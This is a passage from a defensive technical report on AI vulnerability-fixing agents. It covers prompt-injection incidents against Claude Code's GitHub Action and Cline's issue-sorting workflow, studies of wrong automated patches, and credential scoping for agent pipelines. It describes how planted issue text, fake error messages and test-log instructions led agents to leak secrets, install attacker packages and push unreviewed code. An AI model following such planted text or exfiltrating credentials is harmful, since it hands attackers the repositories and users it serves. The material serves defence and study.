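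The agent could reach far more than its task required. Anthropic's workflow for sorting issues gave the agent tools to read and update issues, but none that could push code. But Claude Code also allowed some simple file-reading commands without asking for approval, and a hijacked agent could use them to read the secrets in its environment. One of these was a credential that let the job prove its identity to outside services. Anthropic's server accepted that proof in exchange for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows. An attacker who copied the credential could make the same exchange and then push code without the agent.

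RyotaK's planted text looked like an error message, and the agent ran the attacker's commands while trying to recover from the error. It then wrote the secrets into the issue, where anyone could read them. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed the action itself, and every project that used it would have received the altered version. RyotaK made a test commit to demonstrate the access, and doesn't report that anyone else exploited the vulnerability.

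Anthropic closed the gap within four days by requiring a human to start the agent in both modes. The remaining repairs took until April, partly because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. One problem was that Anthropic's example workflow, which many projects had copied, let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic described this setting as risky in its documentation but still suggested using it to label issues. RyotaK says attackers exploited variants of this misconfiguration before the article came out.

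Anthropic made four further changes:

- It stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, since the summary could reveal secrets.
- It removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude Code starts.
- It made the action ignore issues and comments that someone had edited after the run began.
- It put a wrapper around GitHub's command-line tool to reject arguments that could carry data out.

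Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800.

The case also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' advice to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command, instead of pasting the text into the prompt. Anthropic's workflow already did this, and the agent still followed the planted text after fetching it. Wang and colleagues' example command could also send secrets to an outside server until Anthropic restricted what it would accept.

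### The theft of Cline's publishing token

Cline's developers had a similar workflow, and in February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of their software. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Cline added the workflow, in which Claude Code sorted incoming issues, on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

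On paper, the sorting job had little access, since its GitHub token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't push anything. However, GitHub keeps a cache of files that workflows reuse, and the sorting job shared this cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who could run code in the sorting job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline's software, would later load them.

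This attack combines the two routes. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan tested it on a copy of the repository, using a title that asked the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Claude complied in every test. The planted text only had to persuade the model to install a package, which developers do every day. The package's install script then ran code that the model had no opportunity to inspect.

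Separate tokens for nightly and production releases would not have helped much. On two of the marketplaces Cline used, publishing rights covered all of a publisher's extensions. On npm, the registry for the command-line version, both kinds of release used the same package. A token for nightly releases could therefore publish to every user.

The researcher adnanthekhan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after the researcher published the details on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on a management page that didn't list the exposed token, so the page showed no active tokens. The next day an anonymous person told the researcher that they held working Cline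 credentials. The researcher passed the message on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once.

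This was a real compromise, but the evidence that it began with prompt injection is circumstantial. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* treats it as settled that a planted issue title led to the theft. The researcher is more cautious. The nightly job failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February, which suggests that someone tampered with the cache, and the issue-sorting workflow was the most obvious way in. Nobody has published the issue the attacker used, if there was one.

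Cline stopped using AI to sort issues and said that any future version would have read-only access and no shell. It stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived identity tokens from GitHub, and it now tests that old credentials have stopped working. Its audit found no unauthorised changes to its source code and no other unauthorised releases. Cline conceded that its slow response to the original report had been unacceptable.

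### How far these cases apply to vulnerability fixers

The agents in these cases reviewed code, sorted issues or helped a developer set up a project. None was built to repair vulnerabilities, but Isbarov and colleagues tested an agent that comes closer, one that repairs a project when its automated tests fail.

The workflow downloads the logs of the failed tests and passes them to Claude. The researchers added a test whose failure message contained instructions disguised as deployment steps. In all five runs, Claude wrote the missing code with a security weakness, then moved the label of an existing release to this new, unreviewed version. Anyone whose software fetched that release by its label would have received the flawed code. The workflow's own prompt contributed to this, because it instructed Claude to carry out any deployment steps mentioned in the logs.

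The attack worked only from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub left out a piece of information that the workflow checks before it starts, so the agent never ran. They therefore excluded the attack from their results. An employee with permission to push, or someone who had stolen that employee's account, could still use it.

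A dedicated fixer may be harder for a stranger to reach than an agent that sorts issues. It often starts from a scanner's finding or a developer's decision, so an attacker can't always trigger it by posting a comment. But an attacker who has planted text in a package or a bug report can wait for the next scan. Once the fixer starts, it needs the abilities that made the other cases serious, including a shell, permission to edit files and a way to submit the result. The sorting agents at Cline and Anthropic could have done their jobs without a shell or access to secrets. A fixer doesn't need the secrets either, but it can hardly do its job without running code.

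### Why better models and filters give no guarantee

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they work on, and the training seems to have helped. Isbarov and colleagues describe a 2025 study, AIShellJack, in which researchers put malicious instructions into the rule files of the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The assistants ran the attacker's commands in up to 84% of attempts. In GitInject, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, although earlier models from the same companies had obeyed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in GitInject, still obeyed both. The improvement is hard to measure because the studies used different attacks and products.

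Models also refuse some real attacks. In late February 2026, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to control a Claude-based reviewer through a poisoned instruction file. According to The Next Web, Claude noticed the attempt and refused to comply.

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. In GitInject, pull request descriptions asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reveal a token, and it refused every time, including when the request was reworded ten ways. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model of the same generation, installed the attacker's package in all of adnanthekhan's tests. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a request to install a package doesn't look suspicious the way a request to publish a credential does. A fixing agent installs packages all the time, so a model that treated such requests as a sign of attack would refuse much of its ordinary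 work.

Malicious text can manipulate an agent even when several layers of defence are in place. Fendley and colleagues attacked a Gemini workflow that labelled the user's text as untrusted, gave the model safety rules and allowed only a short list of commands. They disguised their attack as a bug report that asked for routine diagnostic information. The agent used only permitted commands, but one of them could read a credential belonging to the agent's own process. Google has since fixed the flaw. Wang and colleagues don't count a warning in the prompt as a safeguard, because the same model processes both the warning and the attack.

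Filters that screen the text first also let some attacks through, as Goel's experiment showed. A January 2026 review of 78 studies, reported by eWeek, found that attackers can get past many published defences by adjusting their text to the defence. They can often do this in private, because a public repository's workflow file usually shows how the prompt is put together. An attacker can rebuild the prompt and try one version after another, and the project's owner might see only the version that worked. Isbarov and colleagues built such a test loop, and each attempt took less than five seconds.

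Even a very low success rate leaves a lot of room for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real attempts are not independent. In GitInject, repeating the same attack on GitHub always gave the same result, so an attacker would gain little by sending identical text 200 times. Varying the text might not work either, since Claude resisted the ten rewordings. The calculation still shows why a failure rate that would be excellent for an ordinary software bug can be poor protection against an attacker looking for the rare input that works.

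Instruction files are harder still, because the agent is supposed to obey them. They tell it the project's conventions, and would be of little use if it ignored them. Once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as the owner's, the model may have no way to tell the difference. But the harness can check which branch a file came from, so it could load instructions only from the version of the code that the owner has approved. That would block this route of attack without any change to the model, but it would not stop a malicious install script, which runs regardless of what the model has learned to refuse.

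## How often are automated fixes wrong, and what catches them?

A fixing agent can write a bad patch even when no attacker is involved. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 0.5% to about 75%, partly because the studies test different agents and count different things as wrong.

### Four levels of correctness

A patch can be correct in a weak sense or a strong one:

- It builds, meaning that the changed program still compiles.
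- It blocks the known exploit, so the input that demonstrated the flaw no longer works.
- It removes the cause, so no other input can exploit the same flaw.
- It also preserves behaviour, so everything legitimate that the program did before still works.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe a patch that blocked the known exploit but left the cause in place. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a file in an archive could have a name that made the library write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. In 2025 they replaced it with a stricter check. In simplified form, the two differ by one slash:

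```java
// 2016
if (!path.startsWith("/srv/uploads"))  refuse();

// 2025
if (!path.startsWith("/srv/uploads/")) refuse();
```

| Where the file would go | Correct result | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/uploads/a.txt` | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| `/srv/a.txt` (the reported attack) | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/srv/uploads_old/a.txt` | Refuse | Allows | Refuses |

The 2016 check compares characters rather than whole folder names, so it accepts any neighbouring folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name. It would still have passed a test that repeated the reported attack. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this mistake "patch the exploit," and developers made it here years before language models could write patches.

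A cruder patch could stop both attacks by refusing every file name with two dots in a row, which the attacks use to get out of the folder. But it would also reject a harmless file called `draft..txt`.

### How the error rate depends on the check

Many benchmarks count a patch as correct if it stops the original exploit and the project's tests still pass. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) treats the exploit test as "a reliable indicator of patch correctness." *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) disputes this scoring because a patch can pass by disabling the feature or by blocking only that exploit.

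Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, checked patches more strictly, as did Iranmanesh and colleagues.

| Study | Flaws | What wrote the patches | Extra check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 planted in C and Java projects | Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two experts reviewed patches that had passed the build, exploit and tests | Experts rejected 20 of 53 for Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (46%) |
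| Shen and colleagues | 213 in C and C++ projects | 11 agents using various models | Several exploits, then a comparison with a correct fix on harmless inputs | For the top three agents, over 97% blocked the original exploit, 75–82% blocked the others too, and about half also preserved behaviour |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects | P2Patch's patching agent | A second agent attacked the patched program | It found a new exploit in 41% of runs |

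The counts for Claude Code and MultiRetrieval seem to be per flaw rather than per patch. Subtracting the 20 rejected results from 53 leaves 33, the number of flaws that Claude Code fixed correctly in at least one of three runs. A single run would probably fix fewer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

The experts found several kinds of error. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping its repetitions, without fixing the cause. A patch to an image library prevented a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another patch caused a memory leak by removing a line that frees memory.

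Shen and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by keeping only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed. An agent that patches only the crash site will usually fail. In one example, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. An agent added a check where the crash happened. That stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still read the wrong memory, and some calls now silently produced wrong answers.

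The habit also appeared outside the selected flaws, on an older benchmark called SEC-bench. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks there. Developers had fixed 92 of those flaws away from the crash, but in 64% of these cases the agent's patch changed a function involved in the crash. About a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' published fixes, so the agents may have remembered some answers from training.

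The 41% figure in *P2Patch* is for intermediate patches. The system gives each new exploit back to the patching agent, which must block it too. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. Of the unseen exploits that the official fixes block, P2Patch blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code.

Two other studies found that many apparent fixes don't fully solve the problem. *CodeMechanic* (2026) manually audited 51 patches that stopped the reported crash and found that only 17 did the same job as the developers' own repair. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) judged 24.8% of model-written patches fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure, and the study considers these the most dangerous to deploy. Because nothing appears broken, a team has little reason to check them again.

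OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports a far lower figure, a rollback rate of 0.53% for fixes the company's agents wrote during an internal security campaign. A separate survey of language models in vulnerability research, also titled *SoK* (2026), cites this rate as evidence of expert-level patching. But OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes it made, and people review consequential changes before they go live. A rollback rate also counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and undid, so the 2016 fix in plexus-utils would have counted as a success for nine years.

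The same survey reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, fixed 80%. A team would probably gain more from better checks than from switching between those models.

### What DARPA's 68% means

Zhang and colleagues took their 63 flaws from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities.

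The best-known result is that the teams patched 68%, but it is easy to get the denominator wrong. The main text of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes it as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified." The teams identified 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, which would be 80%. An editor's note on the same announcement gives the correct basis:

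43 patched ÷ 63 planted = 68%

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the rate at 61%, based on a count of 70 planted flaws. The organisers later corrected that count to 63.

These percentages count a flaw as patched if at least one of the seven teams fixed it, even if other teams submitted bad patches for it, so they don't measure how often a patch was right. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of individual teams' patches. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 83.8%, and Trail of Bits, in second place, reached 79.2%. Two other teams reached only 31.7% and 23.3%, largely because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

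A fifth team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches, but it filtered its patches strictly and may have worked on easier flaws. Its filter included five minutes of fuzzing (running the patched program on many automatically generated inputs). The more accurate teams generally used fuzzing, tested each patch against several exploits or had a model criticise it.

### The four checks in Anthropic's harness

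Anthropic's harness uses some of the same methods. Its grader agent runs the build, the original exploit and the project's tests. A fresh find agent then attacks the patch.

A build check catches code that doesn't compile, but it doesn't show whether the flaw is gone. If a patch deleted all the code inside an upload function, the program might well still build.

Rerunning the original exploit catches patches that do nothing, but it misses other routes to the same flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches can therefore pass even though only one removes the cause. A broken test can also look like a successful repair. For example, the exploit fails if the program times out before reaching the flaw, so P2Patch records that result as inconclusive.

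*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful step to the exploit check, which is to remove the patch and confirm that the exploit works again. All 23 patches in its trial passed. The paper does not claim that they are correct, partly because the agent reported its own results and nobody reran the tests. Only 11 of the 23 came from an independent project.

The project's test suite catches damage to features that have tests. Experts in Zhang and colleagues' study rejected patches that changed a program's behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover. The tests are less reliable if the agent can edit them, so the grader should run the original versions alongside any new ones.

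The fresh find agent can catch a patch that blocks only the original exploit, and the results from P2Patch suggest that this check is worthwhile. However, an agent that finds no way around a patch may not have looked long enough or in the right place. Anthropic's reference version also looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it can't detect a flaw that lets a user read someone else's files without crashing anything until the team adapts the harness. An agent looking for crashes also doesn't check that customers can still upload their files after the patch.

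Anthropic calls autonomous patching an open issue that its harness doesn't fully solve. Even a patch that passes all four checks may not be suitable for the project's maintainers to adopt. Which flaws matter most depends on where the code runs. Many of Anthropic's partners say that triage and patching are now their bottlenecks, and Anthropic advises teams to set aside substantial engineering time for both.

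### What human reviewers catch

Expert reviewers can catch errors that every automated check misses, as they did in patches from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes expert judgement as usually reliable but too slow for modern backlogs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, checking the patches took one person-week per agent.

Open-source projects have few people to check automated fixes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps such projects, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. This shifts some of the work from the maintainers to the engineers.

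Reviewers miss defects too. Iranmanesh and colleagues identified 14 gaps in official fixes that the projects themselves later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. When Shen and colleagues audited developers' security fixes for their benchmark, they discarded some because the fix had not removed the cause. These cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors in an agent's patches. That rate is probably higher in everyday work than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the experts' only task was to look for wrong patches. A developer with a queue of pull requests has less time and may trust passing tests.

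Help Net Security asked GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira in an interview who is responsible for the incident when an AI patch closes one flaw and opens another. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what gets merged. That leaves open who bears the losses when a bad suggestion passes review. Either way, the customer's staff will have to deal with any service it breaks.

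Oliveira also wants each fix to come with a description of the risk and evidence that the flaw is gone and the program still works as intended. This should make reviewing faster. But if the evidence is one blocked exploit and a passing test suite, the reviewer learns little about the errors those checks miss.

### Whether the approved change is what runs

An approval may cover less than the reviewer thinks. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals tied to a single file, such as a workflow that deploys a service. The workflow may read other files that determine what it deploys and with which permissions. If someone changes one of those files after the approval, a check of the approved file will still pass.

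Changes to files that an approved run would read are common. Hossen found 542 commits with such changes in the history of 20 public repositories, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file itself unchanged. These commits were all ordinary development, but an attacker could also change a file the run reads without editing the approved one. In one demonstration, Hossen changed one line in a separate settings file and reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

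The simplest remedy is to approve a particular commit, a snapshot of every file in the repository, and run exactly that snapshot. Any later change then requires a new approval, even if it doesn't affect the run. A narrower approval could cover only the files the run reads. In the 20 repositories, this would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

Somebody has to list those files correctly, though. When Hossen gave the task to Codex and Claude Code, they included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, the agent approved a cloud deployment without listing any of the files that described it. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from a source a program can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of the files it reads.

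These experiments concern approvals of deployments and commands, not reviews of security patches, but a fixing agent's work may depend on both. Even after a reviewer approves a sound patch to the upload function, a later change to a deployment setting can leave the old version running.

A merged fix may not reach users. In follow-up checks, OpenAI found that some fixes it had merged were not running on its machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* now advises companies not to consider a fix finished until they have retested it after deployment.

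### If an agent opens 2,000 pull requests

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 fixes, 5% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. These rates are only an illustration:

2,000 × 5% = 100 wrong fixes

100 × 80% = 80 caught

100 − 80 = 20 bad merges

If reviewers reject no good fixes, they merge 1,920 fixes, of which about 1% are bad. The 20 bad merges don't justify leaving the other 1,900 flaws unfixed.

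The company may never discover all 20 bad merges. If it finds and undoes only ten, its rollback rate is 10 ÷ 1,920, or 0.52%, almost the same as OpenAI's. This example doesn't show how many mistakes OpenAI missed, but it does show that the bad-merge rate can be twice the rollback rate.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. At the 38% error rate that Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Code, 760 of the fixes would be wrong, and reviewers who caught 80% of those would let 152 through. To keep bad merges to 20, reviewers would have to catch about 97%.

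Careful review on that scale would also take a lot of time. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study spent two person-weeks on 110 results that had passed the automated checks. At that pace, 2,000 fixes would take about 36 person-weeks. The comparison is rough, since the experts may have read several patches for one flaw, but few teams could spare even a third of that time. If reviewers hurried and caught only half the errors, the number of bad merges would rise from the original 20 to 50.

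Some of the 20 wrong fixes would do more harm than others. When a fix breaks a page, people usually complain and someone repairs it. But a fix that leaves a login flaw open may be worse than no fix at all, because the company closes the alert and stops looking.

### Should any fixes merge automatically?

Review delays good fixes as well as bad ones, and attackers can use a known flaw while its patch waits in a queue. Reviewing simple changes also leaves less time for difficult ones. Suppose one narrow class of fix is wrong 0.5% of the time. On average, one in 200 would be wrong, so reviewers who catch 80% of errors would prevent 0.8 bad merges by reading all 200. They could probably prevent more by spending those hours on authentication code.

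Some teams already let dependency bots merge small updates once the tests pass. OpenAI argues for expanding agents' autonomy in steps. It started with small batches and human review, then removed manual steps as it came to trust the results. It decided separately how much work the agents could do and what they could change.

OpenAI still has people review consequential changes. Its playbook says that Ramp, a financial technology company, does something similar: agents fixed about 100 issues there in six days, and people reviewed the pull requests. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool has resolved 500,000 findings automatically, in addition to more than 70,000 fixes that people confirmed. SecurityWeek doesn't explain what "resolved" means, and a tool can close a finding without merging a patch, so the number is weak evidence for automatic merging.

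A fix that looks routine can also be wrong. The flawed check in plexus-utils was a short, standard safeguard. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents often handled textbook problems well, including unsafe settings in programs that read XML files, but one patch for that XML problem omitted a critical setting. The type of flaw is therefore a poor guide to which fixes can skip review.

The agent shouldn't decide whether its own change is routine, because an attacker who hijacked it could have it label a back door as a routine update. A conventional program can inspect the diff instead and allow only certain edits, such as changing one package's version number to a release that fixes a known flaw. Such an edit is much easier to verify than new code from a model, although the release itself could still be malicious.

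A team would also need evidence that the error rate is low. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.5%, the team would need about 600 independent fixes in a row without an error. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the team would need about 750 in a row without a detected error. A team that switches to a new model, or substantially changes the agent's instructions, can't assume the old record still applies.

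Few narrow classes of fix will quickly reach 750 cases at a single company. Vendors could pool results from many customers, but they would have to publish how many fixes they counted and how they looked for mistakes. OpenAI gave neither with its rollback figure. Until such evidence exists, automatic merging is easiest to defend for version updates that a program can verify and the company can quickly undo. Extending it to all 2,000 fixes in the example would increase bad merges from 20 to 100.

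## What credentials should the fixing stage hold?

The agent that writes a fix shouldn't hold any secrets. The job that submits the fix needs one token, which should work for a single repository and expire within an hour. GitHub's tokens make most of this possible, but none can restrict a push to one branch. A hijacked agent can also misuse a token without seeing it.

### What a thief could do with each secret

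Six kinds of secret can end up within a fixing agent's reach.

| Secret | What a thief could do with it | Does the upload fix need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Read private code and push changes in every repository it covers | Only to submit the patch |
| Model API key | Run the model at the company's expense, and perhaps read files stored in the account | The agent needs the model, but a proxy can hold the key |
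| Package-registry token | Publish a malicious version to everyone who installs the package, without touching the repository | At most to download private packages, never to publish |
| Cloud credential | Read or change whatever its role allows, such as a customer database | No |
| Signing key | Make malicious code look like a genuine release until users stop trusting the key | No |
| Developer's login | Act as that developer in every system the login opens | No |

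GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists places where a hijacked agent with a shell could look for secrets, including configuration files, the SSH keys that log a developer in to other machines, the information Linux exposes about running programs, and workflow logs.

A developer's login is often the most powerful of the six, and an agent on the developer's laptop inherits it without anyone deciding to grant it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step had Claude read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training it to distrust planted text didn't help, because the request came from its own user. The attack would have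 failed if the agent had been unable to read the credentials file.

A fixer doesn't need a signing key, even if the repository accepts only signed commits. *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that GitHub's agent product submits changes through an interface that signs them by default. The signature confirms where a commit came from, but a back door written by a hijacked agent would be signed too.

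### Which GitHub token to use

The table compares the four main options, using GitHub's reference on credential types and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

| Token | Repositories | Permissions | Lifetime | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All of the owner's, and all they can access in their organisations | Broad categories | No expiry unless the owner sets one | The owner deletes it; an organisation can block classic tokens but can't see individual ones |
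| Fine-grained personal access token | Selected repositories of one user or organisation | Chosen one by one | Up to a year, or no expiry | The owner or the organisation |
| GitHub App installation token | Up to 500 named repositories, or all those the app can access | Any subset of the app's own | One hour | The app's owner revokes it, or the organisation uninstalls the app |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The one that contains the workflow | Set in the workflow | Until the job ends | None by hand |

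A classic GitHub token is the worst choice for a fixer. If a developer with access to 300 repositories gives their token to an agent, the agent can access all 300. GitHub deletes classic tokens that nobody has used for a year, but a fixer may use its token every day, which would prevent that deletion.

A company whose fixer sends patches to other people's open-source projects may still need a classic token, because no other kind of personal access token can write to a public repository that belongs to strangers. The company could create the token from a separate account that has no access to its own code, or have a person submit the patches.

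For a fixer that serves many repositories, an installation token is usually the best option. The harness can request a new one for each fix, naming the repository and the permissions. But GitHub makes both choices optional. If the harness doesn't name a repository, the token covers every repository the app can access. For an app installed on 300 repositories, the exposure is:

300 repositories × 1 hour = 300 repository-hours

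If the harness requests a token for only one repository, a leaked token exposes that repository for at most one hour. The harness requests these tokens with the app's private key, which is a long-lived secret. Anyone who steals the key can create new tokens for every repository the app can access, so the key must never be in the agent's environment.

The `GITHUB_TOKEN` is simpler for a fixer that runs inside the repository's own workflow, because GitHub creates one for each job. GitHub says the token lasts at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on a company's own. To prevent endless loops, most actions taken with the token don't start other workflows. This also stops a hijacked agent from using a push to start a privileged job, but it means the project's tests don't start automatically on the agent's pull request. If a team switches to another token so that the tests run, the agent's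 pushes will also start every other workflow that runs on a push.

Short-lived tokens can be harder to revoke in an emergency. GitHub gives the owners of large corporate accounts bulk actions for serious incidents, but these don't affect installation tokens or the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A company can switch off GitHub Actions to prevent new `GITHUB_TOKEN`s, and cancelling the job should end the current token, which expires when the job finishes.

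Revoking a longer-lived token may not undo everything a thief did with it. If an organisation revokes a fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with it keep working, so the organisation also has to look for those. Revoking a leaked token has become less disruptive since 18 August 2026, when administrators gained the ability to revoke one type of credential at a time, according to Private DevOps' *GitHub credential revocation by token type*. Previously, the emergency controls removed all of a user's credentials at once.

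### Exchanging a job's identity for a temporary credential

Cloud credentials and publishing tokens belong to the jobs that deploy or release software, and even those jobs don't need to store them. They can use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. In GitHub Actions, the exchange has four steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which it can do only if the workflow grants it `id-token: write`.
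2. GitHub issues a signed token that contains the job's repository and branch, the service the token is meant for and an expiry time.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with a trust rule that the company has written.
4. If they match, the provider returns a temporary credential with the permissions the company has chosen, often valid for about an hour.

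Czarniak recommends replacing stored credentials with workload identity federation, the general name for this approach. A thief who copies the repository's stored secrets then gets no cloud key.

The protection depends on the trust rule. In simplified form, a narrow rule and a broad one might look like this:

```text
repo:acme/uploads:ref:refs/heads/main   # jobs on one repository's main branch
repo:acme/*                             # any job in any of Acme's repositories
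```

Suppose the credential gives access to production servers. Under the broad rule, a job that tests an unreviewed branch of a forgotten demo project could obtain it, provided the job can request an identity token. A hijacked fixer with access to that project could then take over the servers by changing a script the job runs. The credential's short lifetime would hardly matter, because the attacker could start another job to get a new one. Under the narrow rule, the test job could not get the credential, but malicious code that someone had merged into the main branch of the uploads repository still could.

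The job that runs the agent shouldn't be able to request an identity token. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action used that ability to obtain a token with write access.

### The minimum permissions for each stage

Each stage needs the following GitHub permissions, assuming a proxy holds the model key. The `contents` permission covers the code.

| Stage | GitHub permissions | Other credentials |
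|---|---|---|
| Build | `contents: read` if the code is private | Read access to private packages, during setup only |
| Recon, find, verify and dedupe | None, if the harness supplies the code | None |
| Report | None for the agent; `issues: write` for a separate job if it files reports on GitHub | None |
| Patch | None, or `contents: read` if the agent's job downloads the code | None |
| Submit | `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` on one repository | None |
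| Tests on the pull request | `contents: read` | None |
| Deployment after the merge | `contents: read` and `id-token: write` | A temporary cloud credential |

Reports need some care, because filing one as an issue on a public repository would reveal the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

GitHub's template for a token that updates code and opens pull requests grants more access than the submit stage needs. It includes `workflows: write`, which lets the holder edit the files that control the project's automation. GitHub tells users to remove this permission if they don't need it, and fixing an upload function doesn't require it.

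GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product that runs AI agents inside a project's automation, lets a team set these limits in a short file. This example would suit the upload fix:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read              # the agent's job can read code but not push it

safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    base-branch: main         # propose the change to the main branch
    draft: true               # always open a draft; the agent can't override this
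    max: 1                    # one pull request per run
    max-patch-files: 5        # reject a patch to more files (the default is 100)
    fallback-as-issue: false  # otherwise the job also needs issues: write
```

The file doesn't give the agent any write permission. GitHub's software reads the `safe-outputs` section and creates a separate job with `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write`.

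### Why a token can't be restricted to one branch

Czarniak advises limiting a token to one repository and one branch. When a harness requests a GitHub installation token, it can limit the token to specific repositories and permissions, but not to a branch.

A Git branch is a name that points to one version of the code, and `contents: write` lets the holder create, move or delete such names throughout the repository. The token that creates a branch for the upload fix can therefore also push to the main branch, move the label of an existing release, or merge the pull request it has just opened. Branch rules, unlike the token's permissions, can block some of these actions.

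Another way to enforce the limit is to put software between the agent and the repository. GitHub does this with Copilot cloud agent, its hosted coding agent. The agent can't run `git push`, so GitHub pushes the agent's changes, either to a new branch or to the branch of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help.

### Keeping the token with a broker

A credential broker is a service outside the agent's environment that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely describes two kinds.

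One option is a proxy that adds the credential to the agent's web requests as they leave. The agent can then keep using ordinary tools, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again. The operator must therefore install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the operator has to redirect their traffic to the proxy.

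The other kind gives the agent a custom tool, such as "submit this patch." The tool sends the patch to a service outside the sandbox, which adds the token and contacts GitHub. This avoids the decryption and makes it easier to restrict what the agent can do. For example, the service can accept patches only for the uploads repository and choose the branch name itself, so that it offers no command for pushing to the main branch.

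Either way, the operator can keep the secrets in one place and log every use. A malicious script in the agent's container can't copy the token and use it from another machine, so the attacker loses access when the company shuts down the container. If the token itself had leaked, the attacker could keep using it until it expired.

### How a hijacked agent can misuse a brokered token

A broker keeps the token secret, but it still acts on requests from an agent that an attacker may control. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos, who develops Airut, describes how this happened in a test of the tool, which lets people assign coding tasks to Claude Code by email or Slack.

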